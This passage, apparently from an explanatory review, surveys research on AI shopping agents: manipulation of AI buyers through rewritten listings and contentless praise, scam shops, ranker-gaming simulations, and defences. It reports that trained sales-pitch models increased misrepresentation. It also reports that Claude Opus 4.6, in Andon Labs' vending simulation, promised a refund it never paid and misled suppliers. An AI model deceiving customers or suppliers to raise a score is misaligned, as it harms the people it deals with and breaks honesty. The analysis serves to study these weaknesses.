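Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a customer wants tacos that typically cost $12, from a restaurant with parking, the value is $24. Paying $13 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of 24 − 13 = 11, while paying $10 at a restaurant without parking gives −10 because the fit is 0. The researchers created all the data, so unlike any real shop, they know the true goal exactly.

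When the search returned only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total utility by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

A likely reason is that the agents accepted offers too quickly. In a separate test, they chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Accepting the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, but an agent that contacts many unsuitable restaurants is more likely to get its first offer from one of them.

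Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes by the agents rather than misaligned incentives. They had told the agents to maximise the customer's utility, so this looks like a failure of judgement, although what the models' developers rewarded in training may have contributed. Whatever the cause, sellers would have a strong incentive to adapt. If the fastest reply wins, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from improving its food. A marketplace could remove the incentive to reply quickly by collecting offers for a minute and showing them to the agent together in random order, though agents might then favour whichever offer they read first.

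### Listings rewritten for AI buyers

Sellers can also use AI to rewrite the product descriptions that buying agents read. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model one product's description and every competitor's market share, and asked it to make the description more appealing without inventing features. In three-quarters of the cases, the new description had no statistically significant effect on market share. Some of the other effects were large, including a gain of 21.8 percentage points for a mousepad when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. The average gains were between 2.7 and 5.6 points.

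Only one seller rewrote its listing in each test. If all eight sellers did the same, they couldn't all gain share, because market shares add up to 100%. Buyers would benefit only if they learned more about the products from the new descriptions.

Praise that contains no information can influence a model's choices as much as information does. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools and found that such praise shifted their choices by about 43 percentage points. Praise never led the two main models to pick a tool that lacked the required language or region. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low, heavy praise raised one model's choices of that tool from 16% to 51%. The researchers chose the comparison behind this last result after seeing the data, so it needs repeating.

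Some sellers have no product to deliver. Android Authority, citing The Guardian, reports that cloned online shops have appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next, fraudsters put up copies of its old website to target shoppers still looking for it. People who ordered lost their money and exposed their payment details. In November, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned that AI bots were accidentally steering shoppers to scam sites.

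### Twenty rounds of adapting to a ranker

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulate what happens when many writers keep adapting to the same AI ranker. The simulation covers six areas, including retail, books and news, with 20 queries in each and between five and ten documents per query. Each round works as follows:

1. One model ranks the documents for each query.
2. A statistical procedure compares the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, readability and the number of named sources, and picks the five that best predict success.
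3. Another model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average, with instructions to preserve the facts.

A third model scores the documents' quality every five rounds. The researchers then calculate the correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality. In a control version, the rewrites target randomly chosen features.

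| | Correlation at the start | After 20 rounds | Change | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. The ranker never changed, so the writers' adaptation made the winning features less informative. The random-target control suggests that rewriting alone doesn't explain most of the drop.

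However, the documents didn't generally get worse. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. Variety barely changed either, although the "H" in CHASE stands for homogenisation. In retail, the average similarity between documents fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.720. The ranker's preferences were also only weakly correlated with quality to begin with.

The rewrites could do harm that these averages don't show, such as giving a product a made-up battery life that a shopper then relies on. Gao, Su and colleagues audited 3,472 rewrites and detected fabricated information in 3.4%. A document that never reaches the top tenth would be rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried the same independent risk, about 18% of such documents would pick up at least one fabrication.

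### Training a seller to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide the clearest evidence about training on a reward, because they chose the reward themselves and tested the models before and after training. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from the Amazon descriptions of 1,024 electronic products. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who compared two pitches for each product, chose one and gave their reasons. El and Zou then trained the models on the pitches that most customers chose. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' reasons.

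El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation, and human evaluators validated its checks. The gain in the table is the trained model's share of wins minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Gain in wins | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
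| Llama, choices and reasons | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and reasons | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, but the product description didn't mention silicone. The models made such claims even though El and Zou had told them to be truthful.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. That still matters for a retailer with millions of listings, but most of the trained model's pitches contained no false claim that the check could detect.

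Misrepresentation also can't explain most of Llama's gain. Even if every deceptive pitch in the 2.60% had turned a certain loss into a win, that would account for less than half of the 5.9 points. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by around half, yet its sales hardly increased. In these tests, deception looks more like a by-product of learning to write persuasively than the reason the pitches sold, so a seller could probably remove the false claims and keep most of the extra sales.

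### A shop scored by its bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. The model buys stock, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to do whatever it took to maximise that balance, promised a customer a refund and never paid it. The model also promised suppliers exclusive business to get better prices, while buying from others.

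A £3 refund lowers this score by £3 unless refusing it would lose future sales. If the simulated customers don't tell anyone and the suppliers never find out, honesty adds nothing to the balance. The balance was part of the model's instructions, and Andon Labs hadn't trained the model on it. So the case shows how a model can behave when given a narrow objective, but not that a trained reward caused the behaviour.

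An agent can also fail by giving too much away. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI agent to give away its entire stock, along with a games console and a live fish. A good shopkeeper refuses unreasonable requests and pays what it owes. Rewarding an agent for its bank balance reliably encourages the first behavior, but encourages the second only when cheating has consequences.

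### From simulated markets to real ones

These experiments are useful for showing that a weakness exists and roughly what triggers it, but much less useful for estimating how often real shoppers lose money.

How often an agent encounters a trap matters as much as how it reacts. If an agent buys a fake deal 37% of the times it sees one, and one search in fifty includes a fake deal, fewer than 1% of its purchases will be fake deals. But successful tricks become more common as more sellers adopt them. Few of the simulations allow for this feedback. In Bansal and colleagues' market, nobody can learn from past transactions, and the ranker in *CHASE* never changes. On a real platform, sellers could see which tricks work and improve them, and the platform might limit the damage by retraining its ranker or banning sellers.

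The simulated shops also leave out much of the information an agent could use. Allouah and colleagues' shop has no product pages, so an agent can't check a rating against further details. But they found similar position and label effects when they gave the agents a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so these biases don't come only from the layout of one artificial page.

Simulated customers are another weak point. El and Zou checked theirs by asking people which of two product descriptions made them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to its result with simulated customers. But the participants didn't spend money, receive the product or leave a review, so the check supports the claim about persuasion but doesn't show how long a misleading seller would keep its customers.

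Most of the detailed experiments tested models from 2025, and newer models may have fewer of these faults. The Visa test and the fake-deal test are both from November 2026, so the general problem hasn't gone away, but the weights in the table above have probably changed.

### Defences

Clearer instructions helped a lot in Tool-Lab, where a specific goal raised the success rate under costly inspection from 29% to 83%. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect, but telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. In El and Zou's study, misrepresentation rose despite an instruction to be truthful. Instructions seem to work better when they tell an agent what to look for than when they tell it to stop doing something. The user also has to know what to ask for, because asking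 for coffee at the lowest price per gram may result in coffee that tastes bad.

Inspecting products before purchase helps if the agent inspects the right thing. In Tool-Lab, making inspection free raised the success rate from 29% to 89% when the goal was vague. In Bansal and colleagues' market, Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it found, but the extra effort didn't lead to better results.

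The format of the information also affects how well agents choose. In *Advertising to Agents*, putting numerical limits in separate fields instead of sentences raised one small model's correct choices from 49% to 88%. For the other main model, only removing the sales text helped. A marketplace could make both changes and also shuffle the order of the listings. Someone would still have to verify the numbers, because sellers can enter false ones in separate fields as easily as in sentences.

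Independent quality data would address that problem, but none of these experiments gave a buying agent verified information about how products performed. Gao, Su and colleagues had an independent judge measure quality, but its assessments did not affect the ranking. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which agents buy verified product facts in small transactions and stop when the next fact is worth less than its price. Estimating a fact's value before seeing it is hard, and the Tool-Lab results suggest that agents may buy too little information if the user's goal is vague. The large effect of the "Overall Pick" label suggests that a trusted endorsement would strongly influence agents, so sellers would pay a great deal for a dishonest one.

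The experiments didn't test penalties for deception either. As with the vendors of support agents, the penalty has to be larger when cheating is caught less often. If a false claim adds £2 to the expected profit from a pitch and an auditor catches one in fifty, the fine has to exceed £100. El and Zou's results suggest that the extra profit may often be small, which would make moderate fines effective against ordinary retailers. Fines wouldn't deter someone running a copy of a bankrupt shoe shop's website, who can disappear before anyone issues one. A payment service could better protect buyers from that kind of seller by holding the money until the shoes arrive.
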